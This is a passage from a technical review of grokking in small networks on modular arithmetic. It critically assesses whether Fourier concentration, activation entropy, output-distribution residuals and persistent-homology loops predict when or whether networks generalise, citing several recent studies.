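GELU is a smoother version of ReLU. All three shares are far above the roughly 11% expected from random embeddings of the same size. The two perceptrons ended up almost equally concentrated, although one took three times as long as the other, so the final level is a poor indicator of how long the plateau lasted.

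The gap between the transformer and the perceptrons may come from the training recipe rather than the architecture. Manir and Rupa trained each type with the optimiser and weight decay that suited it. By a rough calculation, decay shrank the transformer's weights by 0.5% per step and the perceptrons' by about 0.03%. Stronger decay should remove more of the noise between the peaks. Separating the two causes would require training a transformer and a perceptron with the same optimiser and decay, over several seeds.

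### Reading a plotted trace

A trace is much easier to read with two vertical lines, one where training accuracy reaches 100% and one where validation accuracy starts to rise. A rise in concentration before the first line may only reflect the competition that He and colleagues describe, which also occurs in a network that is memorising. We would expect a steady climb between the lines if a circuit is forming. A steep rise at the second line fits cleanup, and comes too late to serve as a warning. Some networks develop Fourier structure and never generalise, so even a steady climb on the plateau doesn't guarantee that validation accuracy will rise.

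A horizontal line at the shuffled-row baseline marks the chance level. Finished embeddings differ too much for any one upper level to apply to every run. A flat curve may appear only because the plot pools neurons that use different frequencies.

Authors often plot training steps on a logarithmic scale, which can make a gradual change look sudden because each factor of ten takes up the same width. In Nanda and colleagues' run, the cleanup phase is more than half as wide as circuit formation on a linear scale, but only about a fifth as wide on a logarithmic one. Zhang, Shen and colleagues describe a "precipitous ascent" in the IPR and Gini coefficient of their 48-layer transformer between steps 1,000 and 10,000, but a rise spread over 9,000 steps could be gradual.

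Plotting each frequency's share of the power beneath the summary curve also helps, because the IPR can stay level while the network reorganises if one frequency gains power as another loses it. If the same few frequencies keep gaining power from early in the plateau until the end, the early rise in the summary curve is probably part of the final solution forming. If the frequencies with the most power keep changing, the curve may reflect a spectrum that has not yet settled.

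## How well the measures predict validation accuracy

People use "predict" for four different claims about a Fourier measure that rises during the plateau. The measure may change before validation accuracy does, correlate with accuracy over the course of a run, differ between runs that will generalise and runs that won't, or forecast the step at which a run will generalise.

Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others. Suppose a signal crosses its threshold at step 2,000 in each of five runs, and the runs generalise at steps 6,000, 8,000, 10,000, 12,000 and 14,000. The signal always comes first, but its timing doesn't help predict which run will generalise soonest. Memorising the training set is a similar event that precedes grokking by definition, so any proposed early warning has to be more predictive than memorisation.

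| Claim | Evidence needed | Simple rival to beat |
|---|---|---|
| The signal moves first | Many runs, close checkpoints, a threshold fixed in advance | The step at which the network has memorised its training set |
| It correlates with accuracy within a run | A correlation that survives removing the trend over time | The number of training steps so far |
| It separates runs that will generalise from runs that won't | Runs that never generalise, and a false-alarm rate | Weight decay and other settings known before training |
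| It forecasts when | The error on unseen runs, at a stated distance from the event | Memorisation plus the average delay in earlier runs |

Within a run, most quantities drift in one direction during the plateau, and two steadily drifting curves correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. Successive checkpoints are also similar, so a thousand checkpoints from five runs may provide little more evidence than five independent observations.

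Testing whether a measure separates runs that generalise from runs that don't requires some failed runs. Memorisation would trigger the alarm in all the failed runs too, because it happens whether or not the network later generalises. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) sorts failures into runs that stopped too early, runs that learned a wrong structure, and runs built so that they cannot acquire the ability. An alarm in a run that stopped too early may be correct. Howe also requires at least five failed runs in both the training and test sets of every split, having found that a threshold fitted with only one failed run was meaningless.

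Error on unseen runs is not enough to judge a forecast of when validation accuracy will jump, because a rule that fires just as accuracy jumps will time every run almost perfectly but give no advance warning.

### Activation entropy and its lead over accuracy

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* tests a single measure against several of these claims. The team trained a one-layer transformer on 20% of the pairs at p = 97, from ten random starting points. Every 200 steps they ran the same 512 training pairs through the network and recorded the activations just before the output layer, 128 numbers for each pair. The covariance matrix of these activations describes how the 128 numbers vary together, and its eigenvalues λ₁ to λ₁₂₈ give the variance along 128 perpendicular directions. If qₖ is the share of the total variance along direction k, the entropy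 is

H = −Σₖ qₖ · ln qₖ / ln 128

This is the formula for the normalised entropy of a Fourier spectrum, with directions in place of frequencies. An entropy of 0.61 corresponds to about 19 equally strong directions.

Unlike a Fourier measure, this entropy does not depend on which activations belong to which residues. Shuffling the activations among the input pairs would leave the entropy unchanged but would usually remove the peaks from a Fourier spectrum. A fall in entropy therefore shows that the activations have concentrated in fewer directions, but not that they vary periodically with the residues. The entropy has the advantage that it can be computed without choosing a basis.

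All ten networks had memorised their training pairs by about step 500 and reached 99% validation accuracy at step 14,360 on average. The entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 at that point. The team treat 0.609 as a critical threshold and report that the entropy fell below it in every run before grokking, on average 1,020 steps earlier.

Their own figures contradict this. The threshold, 0.609, is the average entropy at the grokking step in the same ten runs, where the values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Entropy fell steadily, so a run that grokked at 0.654 had not yet reached the threshold. Three of five more runs with the same settings also grokked with entropy above 0.609. The team did not fix the threshold and then test it on new runs. For other tasks, they calculated a new value from the finished runs, 0.589 for multiplication and 0.655 for composing permutations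 of five objects.

The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which dates the collapse to the first checkpoint at which entropy has dropped by more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps, about four times its average rate of fall. By this rule, the collapse came before grokking in all ten runs, with a 95% interval of 890 to 1,140 steps for the mean lead. Entropy therefore began to fall faster before accuracy reached 99%, although accuracy may already have been rising when it did. In the same runs, memorisation came almost 14,000 steps before grokking. On the permutation task, the rule placed the collapse before grokking in only five of ten runs, which the team attribute to the short plateaus there.

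A threshold of this kind may also depend on the architecture. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding matrix, a related measure of how many directions the matrix uses. The rank kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after the networks had generalised. In a transformer without layer normalisation (a step that rescales the activations), 87% of the fall was complete by the grokking step. Adding layer normalisation alone reduced this to 25%.

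In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) claim that the embeddings change before test accuracy rises. They trained a small perceptron at p = 53 and plotted the cosine similarity between every pair of embeddings. Diagonal stripes appeared in the plot, which means that the similarity of two residues depended mainly on their difference. Waves produce this pattern, so the measure is close to a Fourier spectrum. The stripes were faintly visible at epoch 300 (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and clearer at epoch 450, when test accuracy began to rise. Salah and Yevick conclude that the stripes can predict grokking. But training accuracy also reached its maximum at epoch 300, so it was an equally early signal, and they report no false-alarm rate or prediction error on new runs.

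### Correlation with Fourier structure

The entropy study also measured whether the remaining directions carried waves. For each of the ten directions with the most variance, the team calculated its correlation with the cosine and the sine of each of the 48 frequencies in a + b, and kept the largest absolute value. The Fourier alignment is the average of these ten values. In five runs it rose from 0.115 in the untrained network to about 0.25 by the end of memorisation, and to 0.62 on average at grokking.

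The untrained value is about what chance would give, because the best of 96 correlations over 512 random points averages roughly 0.12. It is less clear what a network with ideal waves would score, but the score would usually be below 1, because a perfect wave whose phase is halfway between a cosine and a sine has a correlation of only 0.71 with either.

Before grokking, the correlation between entropy and alignment averaged −0.82 across the five runs (range −0.86 to −0.76). The team infer that entropy can reveal Fourier structure without the need to choose a basis. This is plausible for these networks, but the correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Entropy and alignment moved in opposite directions throughout the plateau, so a strong negative correlation was likely in any case. The combined p-value, below 10⁻¹⁶⁸, was calculated as if hundreds of successive checkpoints were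 independent. Correlating the changes from one checkpoint to the next would be a stricter test.

Both quantities differ from validation accuracy, which stayed near chance for most of this period. Truong and colleagues measured the share of energy outside the final frequencies, which tracked validation loss but can be computed only once the network has finished training.

### Mixing the activations

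*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* tried to prevent the fall in entropy to test whether it causes generalisation. At every training step, the intervention replaced each example's final activations z with a mixture of 90% z and 10% of the next example's activations in the batch. The loss was the average of the losses with and without mixing.

| Condition | Runs that grokked | Mean grokking step |
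|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
| Mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
| Mixing, with the weight norm rescaled to follow normal training | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

The delay from mixing alone was barely significant (p = 0.044), while the delay with rescaling was clear (p = 0.00005). The team conclude that the fall in entropy, rather than the size of the weights, drives generalisation in these networks, but they do not claim to have fully proved causation.

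Even the weaker conclusion is too strong, because mixing does not directly change the entropy. Neighbours in a random batch are unrelated, so mixing multiplies the variance in every direction by about 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which leaves the shares qₖ and the entropy unchanged. If the entropy fell more slowly during training with mixing, the network must have learned differently, and anything that slows learning could have the same effect. Mixing also makes the training task harder, because the output layer receives activations that partly belong to a different question.

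The team did not test rescaling the weights without mixing, so rescaling may have caused some of the extra delay in the last row. They also report that mixing kept the entropy from falling below 0.609, yet all ten of those networks generalised. If the entropy stayed that high in every run, and not only on average, crossing the threshold isn't necessary for grokking.

### Runs that never generalise

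Entropy failed to identify a network that did not generalise in the one perceptron comparison that the team report. At p = 41, the entropy of a multilayer perceptron fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the supposed threshold, while its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. A transformer trained on the same task generalised at about step 1,600. The team nevertheless recommend giving up on runs whose entropy stays high. Their practical guide says that this rule identified all the perceptrons that failed to grok, but it would have missed this one.

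The perceptron's Fourier alignment never exceeded 0.052, so it did not raise the same false alarm. But the transformer's alignment grew only after the model had generalised, so it was a poor early warning in this comparison. The team suggest that perceptrons aren't naturally inclined to learn Fourier features. That can't be true of perceptrons in general, since Gromov trained perceptrons that grokked modular addition, as did Manir and Rupa. The training settings are a more likely explanation.

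*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* gives a fuller account of false alarms for a signal computed from the network's outputs. The method records the log-probability of the right answer on 100 training examples every two steps and summarises these values by 19 quantiles. Within each window of 500 steps, it fits a linear rule that predicts how the quantiles will move. The residual is the movement that the rule does not reproduce, and it tends to be large when the network's behaviour is changing in a new way.

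The researchers tested the residual on 17 new runs of a two-layer transformer at p = 97, of which five grokked and twelve did not. The AUROC was 0.93, meaning that when each run that grokked was paired with each run that didn't, the one that grokked had the higher score in 56 of the 60 pairs. Because there were so few runs, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.75 to 1.00.

An alarm also needs a threshold, and no threshold in the test gave both few false alarms and reliable detection.

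| The alarm fires when the residual exceeds its baseline by | Grokking runs caught in advance | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times, in one window | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times, in two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times, in one window | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not reported |

The researchers had chosen the middle rule beforehand. Excluding one alarm that came too late, the rule raised ten alarms, and four were correct. That is only a modest improvement on the 29% of runs that grokked. The median lead of 1,068 steps (interval 142 to 2,426) also excludes the run with the late alarm, and including it reduces the median to 574 steps. On another set of 16 runs, the same rule never fired, so it missed all five runs that grokked.

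Scoring each run by the highest value a signal reached gave an AUROC of 0.98 for the total weight norm and 0.41 for the residual. But the norm was not useful for timing. When the researchers set thresholds for equal false-alarm rates on one group of runs and applied them to another, the residual detected three of four grokking runs and the norm detected none.

Weight decay probably explains why the norm separated the runs so well. The runs that failed to generalise seem to have had weaker decay, in which case the decay setting would have separated the two groups before training began. Some may also have failed only because they stopped at step 6,000. A few networks in the same study, trained without weight decay, took more than 500,000 steps to generalise. A harder test would use runs with identical settings, only some of which generalise within the step budget.

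Signals based on the curvature of the loss have a similar problem. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports that one such signal rose before test accuracy on several arithmetic tasks, by 1,600 steps in one run. In control runs that never generalised, it still grew to between 30 and 50 times its starting level, well above the tenfold increase that Xu later used as part of an alarm rule.

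The idea of telling the runs apart early goes back to Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*. They also used a Fourier transform, but they applied it to the training loss over time rather than to the embedding across residues, so a large amplitude means that the loss oscillated. They trained transformers at p = 97 over a grid of learning rates and weight decays, and compared the energy of the oscillations in the first 400 steps with validation accuracy after 10,000 steps. Maps of the two quantities over the grid looked similar. But they compared the maps only by eye, set no threshold and did not test new settings. They also counted any network that generalised as grokking, even if it did so without a delay.

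Howe collected a much larger set of 466 grokking runs, including modular arithmetic runs in which the structure had formed but the network was blocked from generalising. No forecaster for modular arithmetic could keep its false alarms to 5%, because the blocked runs showed more signs of progress than successful runs did before they generalised. At first, a spectral measure that needed no labels appeared to give a lead of 34,200 steps, but it raised false alarms on new failing runs in a preregistered confirmation test. It had mostly been detecting Howe's experimental changes to the training rather than the approach of generalisation.

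### Forecasting the step

The entropy study gives a formula for the number of training steps left before grokking:

steps left = 245,000 · (H − 0.609)^1.65

The formula predicts about 5,500 steps left before grokking when the entropy is 0.1 above the threshold, and about 400 when it is 0.02 above. Across all checkpoints before grokking, it explained 54% of the variation in the steps left (R² = 0.543). The team reported a 95% interval of ±6,000 steps for a single run.

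The entropy was compared with six other predictors. The best formula based on the weight norm explained only 7% of the variance, and one based on training accuracy did worse than a constant. The comparison left out the obvious alternative, the number of steps already taken. The published interval for the mean implies that the grokking steps of the ten runs had a standard deviation of roughly 4,000, so forecasting the average for every run would give an interval of about ±8,000 steps. The entropy seems to add some information, but not much.

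The study's headline error of 4.1% is much less impressive than it sounds, because the team measured it one step before grokking, when a forecast of "on the next step" would have had no error. They also tested the formula on held-out runs, fitting it to nine runs and applying it to the tenth, and the average error was 3.2%. But they measured this error one step before grokking too, and they don't indicate that they recalculated the threshold without the tenth run.

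The team also report an average advance warning of 12,370 steps, measured from when the forecast first came within 20% of the right answer to when the model grokked. Nobody watching a run could know that the forecast had come this close, and it might drift away again afterwards. At the starting entropy of 0.78, the formula gives about 13,300 steps, which is close to the average grokking step. A forecast this early may be roughly right more because it is near the average than because of anything in the particular run. A better test would be to fix the formula, apply it to new runs at set times such as steps 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000, and compare its errors with those from always predicting the average.

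On the multiplication and group tasks, Sivasankar compared memorisation with agreement between hidden neurons as predictors of grokking. The agreement signal required FSD_gen to be 0.50 or more for 500 steps. In all 179 runs that grokked, the network memorised its training set before grokking. In every task, memorisation preceded grokking by more steps on average than the agreement signal did.

The timing of the signal only weakly predicted the timing of grokking. Sivasankar ranked the runs within each task by both timings and pooled the results, which gave a correlation of 0.18, or about 3% of the variation in the ranks. The table shows the standard deviations across each task's runs, in steps.

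| Task | Delay from memorisation to grokking | Delay from signal to grokking | Rank correlation of signal and grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, p = 59 | 613 | 1,356 | 0.32 |
| Multiplication, p = 97 | 549 | 1,110 | −0.08 |
| Multiplication, p = 113 | 289 | 1,124 | 0.29 |
| S₅ | 1,142 | 1,518 | 0.53 |
| D₁₆ | 3,377 | 3,267 | 0.17 |
| Z₄ × Z₅ | 1,107 | 1,466 | 0.26 |
| Z₅ × Z₅ | 684 | 1,261 | 0.11 |
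| Z₈ × Z₉ | 208 | 816 | −0.16 |
| Z₈ × Z₈ | 271 | 1,190 | 0.15 |

In eight of the nine tasks, forecasting grokking by adding the average delay to the signal would have been less accurate than adding the average delay to memorisation. Within each task, every run memorised its training set at the same checkpoint, so the memorisation forecast is just the average grokking step and uses no information about the individual run. S₅ had the highest correlation, but it isn't significant after correcting for the nine tasks.

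The concentration of the embedding might predict validation accuracy better than this agreement score does, but Sivasankar suggests that a good forecast would also have to track how quickly the memorised part fades.

### The claims that Sivasankar withdrew

The first version of Sivasankar's paper described agreement between neurons as a cause of grokking and the earliest available predictor of Fourier circuits. The current version withdraws both claims. The experiment behind the causal claim changed the weight decay after the neurons had come to agree. It didn't alter the agreement itself, so it couldn't show what the agreement causes. The claim about prediction was withdrawn because memorisation comes earlier than agreement, and agreement predicts the grokking step poorly.

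The significance test was also faulty. It compared the score with scores from shuffled data, but shuffling changed the score only by rounding error, so the shuffled scores didn't show what range to expect by chance. Sivasankar replaced the shuffled scores with scores from untrained networks.

The early signal also usually appeared before grokking in networks trained on multiplication, when the activations were averaged over pairs with the same product and the residues were put in discrete-log order. It was claimed to be specific to addition because it came late in the multiplication networks, but Sivasankar had averaged those networks' activations over pairs with the same sum instead of the same product.

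The current version also omits the original results on modular addition, after a reader found inconsistent numbers in some of the first version's analyses. Other papers may still rely on the omitted results. Truong, for example, cites a mean lead of about 1,700 steps on modular addition.

### A forecast that passed on unseen runs

Howe gives an example of a successful test for a different ability, copying a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The test used 30 small language models that differed only in random seed. Copying depends on a circuit called an induction head. A component that attends to the previous word usually forms before the induction head, and Howe used it as the signal.

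The signal appeared across the runs in almost the same order as the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977, and it appeared a median of 975 steps earlier. A threshold on the training loss gave the same correlation, but with a median lead of only 50 steps. Howe calibrated a 300-step prediction interval on 15 of the runs, and it contained the step at which the ability appeared in all of the other 15. The same rule, fixed in advance, succeeded in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language.

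Two further experiments showed the limits of the rule. In a language where attending to the previous word was useful in itself, the component also formed in ten models that could not learn to copy, and the alarm fired in all ten. Also requiring early signs of copying removed these false alarms. Periodic embeddings could mislead in the same way if they helped a network with something other than the general rule.

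Halving the learning rate made the gap between the signal and the ability 2.27 times as long, so a forecast based on a fixed number of steps would have failed. The signal still appeared about 84% of the way to the ability, and a forecast based on that proportion was right in all five runs at a new learning rate. In grokking, learning rate and weight decay strongly affect the length of the plateau, so a lead measured as a fraction of the plateau may also carry over to new settings better than a lead measured in steps.

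## Where the spectrum and generalisation disagree

A Fourier measure can give both false positives and false negatives for generalisation. Some networks have clearly periodic weights but fail on held-out pairs, and others answer held-out pairs correctly even though their embedding spectrum has no clear peaks.

### Correct phases in networks that fail

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) found the components of modular addition in networks that got almost every held-out pair wrong. The networks were perceptrons with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons. They have no separate embedding, so their first-layer weights take its place. Swaroop trained them with strong weight decay on 30% of the pairs at p = 97. Up to 30% of these training pairs had random wrong labels, and Swaroop trained 15 networks at each noise level.

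Swaroop scored each neuron by dividing the amplitude of its strongest frequency by its average amplitude. Random weights score between 2 and 3, and Swaroop called a neuron structured if it scored above 7.5. More noise left fewer structured neurons, but in those that remained, the weights for a, for b and for the output all had the same strongest frequency. The output phase was almost exactly the sum of the two input phases, as in Gromov's hand-written solution, with a circular correlation of at least 0.996 at every noise level.

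Swaroop then built an idealised copy of each network to test whether these phases were good enough for addition. The copy kept only each neuron's strongest frequency and three phases. Its input weights were square waves, which switch between 1 and −1, and its output weights were cosines. All amplitudes were equal and all biases were zero. The table gives average accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Wrong labels in training | Trained network | Idealised copy | Idealised copy made just after memorisation |
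|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.9% | 85% |
| 10% | 55% | 99.5% | 84% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 98.5% | 78% |
| 30% | 0.40% | 95.8% | 68% |

The 0.40 is a percentage, so at the highest noise level the trained network got about 26 of its 6,586 held-out pairs right. Random guessing would get about 68. The network probably did worse than guessing because of the structure of the addition table. Each answer occurs only once in each row and column, so the right answer to a held-out pair is never the correct label of a training pair with the same a or b. A network that relies on what it memorised for similar pairs will therefore favour wrong answers.

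The copying procedure doesn't supply the rule, because copies made from random weights scored no better than guessing. But it removes everything except the strongest wave in each neuron, including most of what the network memorised. The 95.8% therefore means that the frequencies and phases suit addition, not that the trained network was close to answering correctly. In the trained network, the memorised part seems to outweigh the rule, as in He and colleagues' "perturbed Fourier solution". More training probably wouldn't have helped, since Swaroop stopped each run only after 50,000 steps without improvement or at 500,000 steps in total. Wrong labels don't always have this effect, since Doshi and colleagues' networks fitted them and still generalised.

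The copies made just after memorisation show that a power measure can also miss a rule that the phases already partly contain. The phases held enough of the rule for a copy to reach 85%, although the networks themselves scored 0.1% or less at that point. In three clean runs that Swaroop examined more closely, no neuron was structured yet, and the average periodicity score was 2.57, the same as for random weights.

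An idealised copy can also fail when the network succeeds. Networks with the tanh activation function reached 99.6% on held-out pairs, but their copies scored 0.8%. Flipping the sign of tanh's input flips the sign of its output, and when all biases are zero, as they are in the copy, this symmetry cancels the wave in a + b that the output layer needs. The copy's failure is therefore weak evidence about the trained network.

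### Addition and subtraction use the same waves

A concentrated embedding spectrum doesn't identify the operation that a network performs. Subtraction has its own angle identities:

cos ω(a − b) = cos ωa · cos ωb + sin ωa · sin ωb

sin ω(a − b) = sin ωa · cos ωb − cos ωa · sin ωb

These are the same four products that addition needs, with two signs changed. For example, with p = 7, a = 5, b = 4 and frequency 1, the product of the cosines is 0.20 and the product of the sines is 0.42. Their difference, −0.22, is the cosine for residue 2, which is 5 + 4 mod 7. Their sum, 0.62, is the cosine for residue 1, which is 5 − 4.

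The ambiguity extends beyond the embedding. Gromov's network adds because each neuron's output phase is φ₁ + φ₂. Changing this phase to φ₁ − φ₂ makes the network subtract, but every set of weights is still a wave of the same frequency and amplitude, so none of the weights' power spectra change. Shifting the output phases by a suitable amount at each frequency would instead make the network compute a + b + 1, so it would get every addition wrong even though its power spectra were unchanged.

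The logits can show whether the network computes a + b or a − b. For one candidate answer, we can arrange the scores for all pairs (a, b) in a grid and take a complex two-dimensional Fourier transform. A function of a + b has its power at (k, k) and (p − k, p − k), while a function of a − b has its power at (k, p − k) and (p − k, k). Adding up all four components for each frequency would hide this difference. The hidden activations are less useful because in Gromov's network they contain the a + b and a − b waves at equal size, and the output weights select one of them.

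A network trained only on correctly labelled additions is unlikely to learn subtraction, since the training pairs would contradict subtraction. The ambiguity matters more when we compare networks trained on different tasks or examine one whose task we don't know. In either case, the embedding spectrum can show that a network places the residues around a circle, but not what it computes from them.

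### When accuracy falls again after grokking

A network can also lose the ability to generalise long after it has grokked. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* followed a perceptron trained on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits for ten million steps. Without weight decay, its test accuracy peaked at around a million steps and then fell to about 50%, while its training accuracy stayed perfect. With a small amount of weight decay, test accuracy fell only slightly. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 113, average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%. Both final accuracies are well above chance, which is 10% for the digits and 0.9% for the additions, although the abstract describes both falls as a return to chance.

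On the digit task, the researchers compared four existing measures of training progress:

- the size of the weights
- the share of nearly inactive neurons
- the entropy of the weights
- how much the output changes when 10% of the weights become zero

None of the measures clearly identified the collapse in accuracy, although some had tracked the earlier rise. The share of inactive neurons, for instance, kept increasing through both. The researchers did not test a Fourier measure on the digits, but they computed spectra for the addition network at three checkpoints.

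| | Before generalising | Generalised | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 13% | 100% | 60% |
| Share of the three main frequencies in the embedding | 28% | 89% | 12% |
| Their share in the output matrix | 28% | 99.7% | 14% |

The embedding spectrum therefore showed the collapse, but it would be a poor guide to accuracy, because the network was far more accurate with a share of 12% than it had been with 28%.

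A few abnormally large weights may be the reason. As a warning signal, the researchers shuffle all the entries of a weight matrix and count the eigenvalues that are too large for a random matrix, which they call correlation traps. Shuffling destroys any pattern, so a trap usually indicates a few abnormally large weights. No layer had any traps before the collapse, and afterwards the layers had about five each, with seven in the embedding.

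A single large entry in a column has a flat spectrum, with equal power at every frequency. A few such entries could hide the peaks in the embedding's spectrum without removing the waves that produce them. To lower the peaks' share of the power from 89% to 12%, the entries would need about eleven times the embedding's earlier power. Growth on that scale is plausible, since the largest eigenvalue computed from the attention keys rose between 43-fold and 94-fold. The absolute power at each frequency would show whether the waves remained, but the researchers report only shares for the embedding.

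They also conclude that the collapsed network's attention keys remained tightly concentrated on the three frequencies, and therefore look for the fault elsewhere. Their figures don't support this conclusion. The three frequencies held 89% of the keys' power in the generalised network but only 14% after the collapse. The 98.5% they cite is the share of power outside the constant term, which can be high even when the spectrum is flat.

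The logits averaged over all pairs with the same error did not show the collapse. They still peaked at the right answer and had the same three main frequencies, and the power at the strongest frequency had grown 48-fold. A plot of that power would have suggested that the rule was getting stronger.

### Generalising without a concentrated embedding

In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) looked for the usual Fourier pattern in a language model with only 11,856 weights and 16 embedding dimensions. Ootani fine-tuned 42 copies on addition modulo 7 and 42 on addition modulo 10, and compared two kinds of Fourier concentration with held-out accuracy. Brackets give 95% intervals.

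| | Modulo 7 | Modulo 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that generalised | 39 | 5 |
| Networks that failed | 3 | 37 |
| Correlation of embedding concentration with accuracy | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Correlation of logit concentration with accuracy | 0.37 (0.08 to 0.61) | 0.65 (0.43 to 0.80) |

To measure logit concentration, Ootani recorded the score of the right answer for every pair and calculated how concentrated the two-dimensional spectrum of these scores was at one frequency. As Ootani acknowledges, the correlation with accuracy holds partly by definition. A network that answers every pair correctly gives the same answer to all pairs with the same sum. If the score of that answer also depends only on the sum, then at modulus 10 only 9 of the 99 non-constant Fourier components can have any power. Even a complete lookup table would show this pattern if its scores were slightly higher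 for some answers than for others.

However, a network can answer both 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 correctly while giving the two right answers different scores. An ideal rotation network gives the right answer the same score for every pair, so its grid would contain no waves. High logit concentration is therefore a sign that a network treats equal sums alike, but it is not good evidence that the network adds by rotation.

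The near-zero result for the embedding is more surprising, but small moduli make it hard to interpret. Modulus 7 has only three frequencies, and modulus 10 has five. A column of random numbers has on average 61% of its power at its strongest frequency at modulus 7 and about 48% at modulus 10, compared with 8% at p = 113. Training therefore has little room to raise the concentration at the small moduli. Ootani also measured each embedding dimension separately, which can hide waves when several frequencies share a dimension.

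The unbalanced groups limit both findings. At modulus 7, any correlation depends heavily on the three networks that failed, and at modulus 10 on the five that succeeded. With 42 networks, a correlation below about 0.3 is also hard to distinguish from zero, so the study can't rule out a weak link between embedding concentration and accuracy. At modulus 10, the embeddings of more accurate networks tended to use fewer independent directions (a correlation of −0.55), but at modulus 7 this correlation was close to zero.

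Ootani's other experiments suggest a limit on early prediction. Changing the number of processor threads alters only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. Of 300 pairs of runs at modulus 10 that differed only in thread count, 49 had one run that generalised and one that did not, although the totals were similar, with 74 runs generalising on one thread and 81 on four. Both runs in a pair start with the same weights, so their spectra must be almost identical early in training, and no measurement taken then could reliably distinguish the run that would generalise from the one that would not.

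Swaroop's clean networks show a milder mismatch. They generalised almost perfectly, with input weights close to square waves. A perfect square wave has about 81% of its power at its own frequency, 9% at three times that frequency and 3% at five times. Its inverse participation ratio (IPR) is therefore about 0.67 instead of 1, even without noise. With ReLU neurons, an IPR below 1 may partly reflect the shape of the waves and does not necessarily mean that training is unfinished.

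### Tasks without a cyclic order

Fourier analysis over residues requires putting them in order, and the wrong order can make the spectrum of a perfect solution look flat. Most tasks outside arithmetic have no correct order. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) searched for loops among the embeddings, using a method that doesn't require knowing which residue each one represents.

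Persistent homology treats each embedding as a point and links all pairs of points closer than a given distance. As that distance grows, the links form loops and later fill them in. A loop's persistence is the range of distances over which it survives. Points spaced around a circle produce one loop with high persistence, while randomly scattered points produce many loops with low persistence.

Tang and colleagues found that in transformers trained on addition modulo 197, the persistence of the most prominent loop stayed near 0.08 during memorisation and rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as the networks generalised. In perceptrons it rose to about 0.3 in the embedding and to between 0.4 and 0.5 in the third hidden layer. The same pattern appeared at two smaller primes. They compared the loop's persistence with a Fourier analysis in one representative run, where the embedding spectrum also concentrated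 in a few frequencies.

No such pattern appeared on MNIST. In the first hidden layer, the most prominent loop strengthened slowly and unevenly, with no sharp change. The total persistence of all loops peaked between steps 25,000 and 50,000 and then declined, and no single loop came to dominate. There is no reason to expect a network to arrange images of digits in a circle. It can learn to classify them without forming a loop or a wave, so the absence of both is not evidence for or against generalisation.

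Even on modular addition, the loops did not change before test accuracy did. In transformers, test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the loops did, with checkpoints every 500 steps. In perceptrons, the two changed at about the same time.

Tang and colleagues also shuffled some of the training labels. Their transformers still grokked with up to 10% of the labels shuffled, and loop persistence in the embedding rose with accuracy. With 20% or more shuffled, the transformers did not generalise within 60,000 steps and the correlation almost disappeared. Tang and colleagues conclude that the loops accompany generalisation rather than memorisation. Swaroop's noisy perceptrons kept the correct phase relation even when they failed. The two results are compatible because Swaroop selected the most periodic neurons, while a loop has to be visible in the embedding as a whole. The architectures,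 weight decay and training lengths also differed.

Activation entropy can be used without assuming that the network learns loops or waves, but it can collapse in a perceptron that never generalises, so it can falsely indicate generalisation.

### Number embeddings in language models

Language models learn periodic number embeddings from ordinary text, so we can use them to test whether such structure implies skill at arithmetic. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. These embeddings had spectral peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model examined. Counts of how often each number occurs in the training text had peaks at the same periods, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

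To test whether the Fourier peaks were informative, researchers trained several architectures of up to about 300 million weights on the same ten billion tokens of text. They then fitted a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict a number's remainder from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe for the remainder modulo 10 scored 85 on the transformer. It scored close to 0 on an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, even though the LSTM's embeddings had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer's.

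A clear peak in the spectrum can account for little of an embedding's variation. A thousand numbers give about 500 frequencies, so a flat spectrum has 0.2% of the variation at each. A wave with 2% would be ten times that level, but the other 98% of the variation would be unrelated to it. A probe can still read the wave if some of the directions it lies in contain little other variation. In the LSTM, the wave's directions also contained strong unrelated variation. Adding shortcut connections between the LSTM's layers reduced this overlap and raised the modulo 10 score from chance to 39.

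Fu and colleagues prove that without any power at period 10 or its harmonics, the ten groups of numbers with the same last digit have identical average embeddings, so a linear probe has no difference in averages to use. They also prove that a probe can do hardly better than guessing however much power there is at those frequencies. A pooled power spectrum doesn't show whether a probe will succeed when that power is present, because it adds up the power over all dimensions and discards its direction.

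The researchers trained a second model on a version of the text in which they had replaced every number with a random one drawn according to the original frequencies. Its embeddings had nearly the same spectral peaks as those of the model trained on the original text, but probes on them scored at chance. When the researchers fine-tuned both models on addition of six-digit and nine-digit numbers, the one trained on the original text learned markedly faster, so the peaks alone do not explain its advantage.

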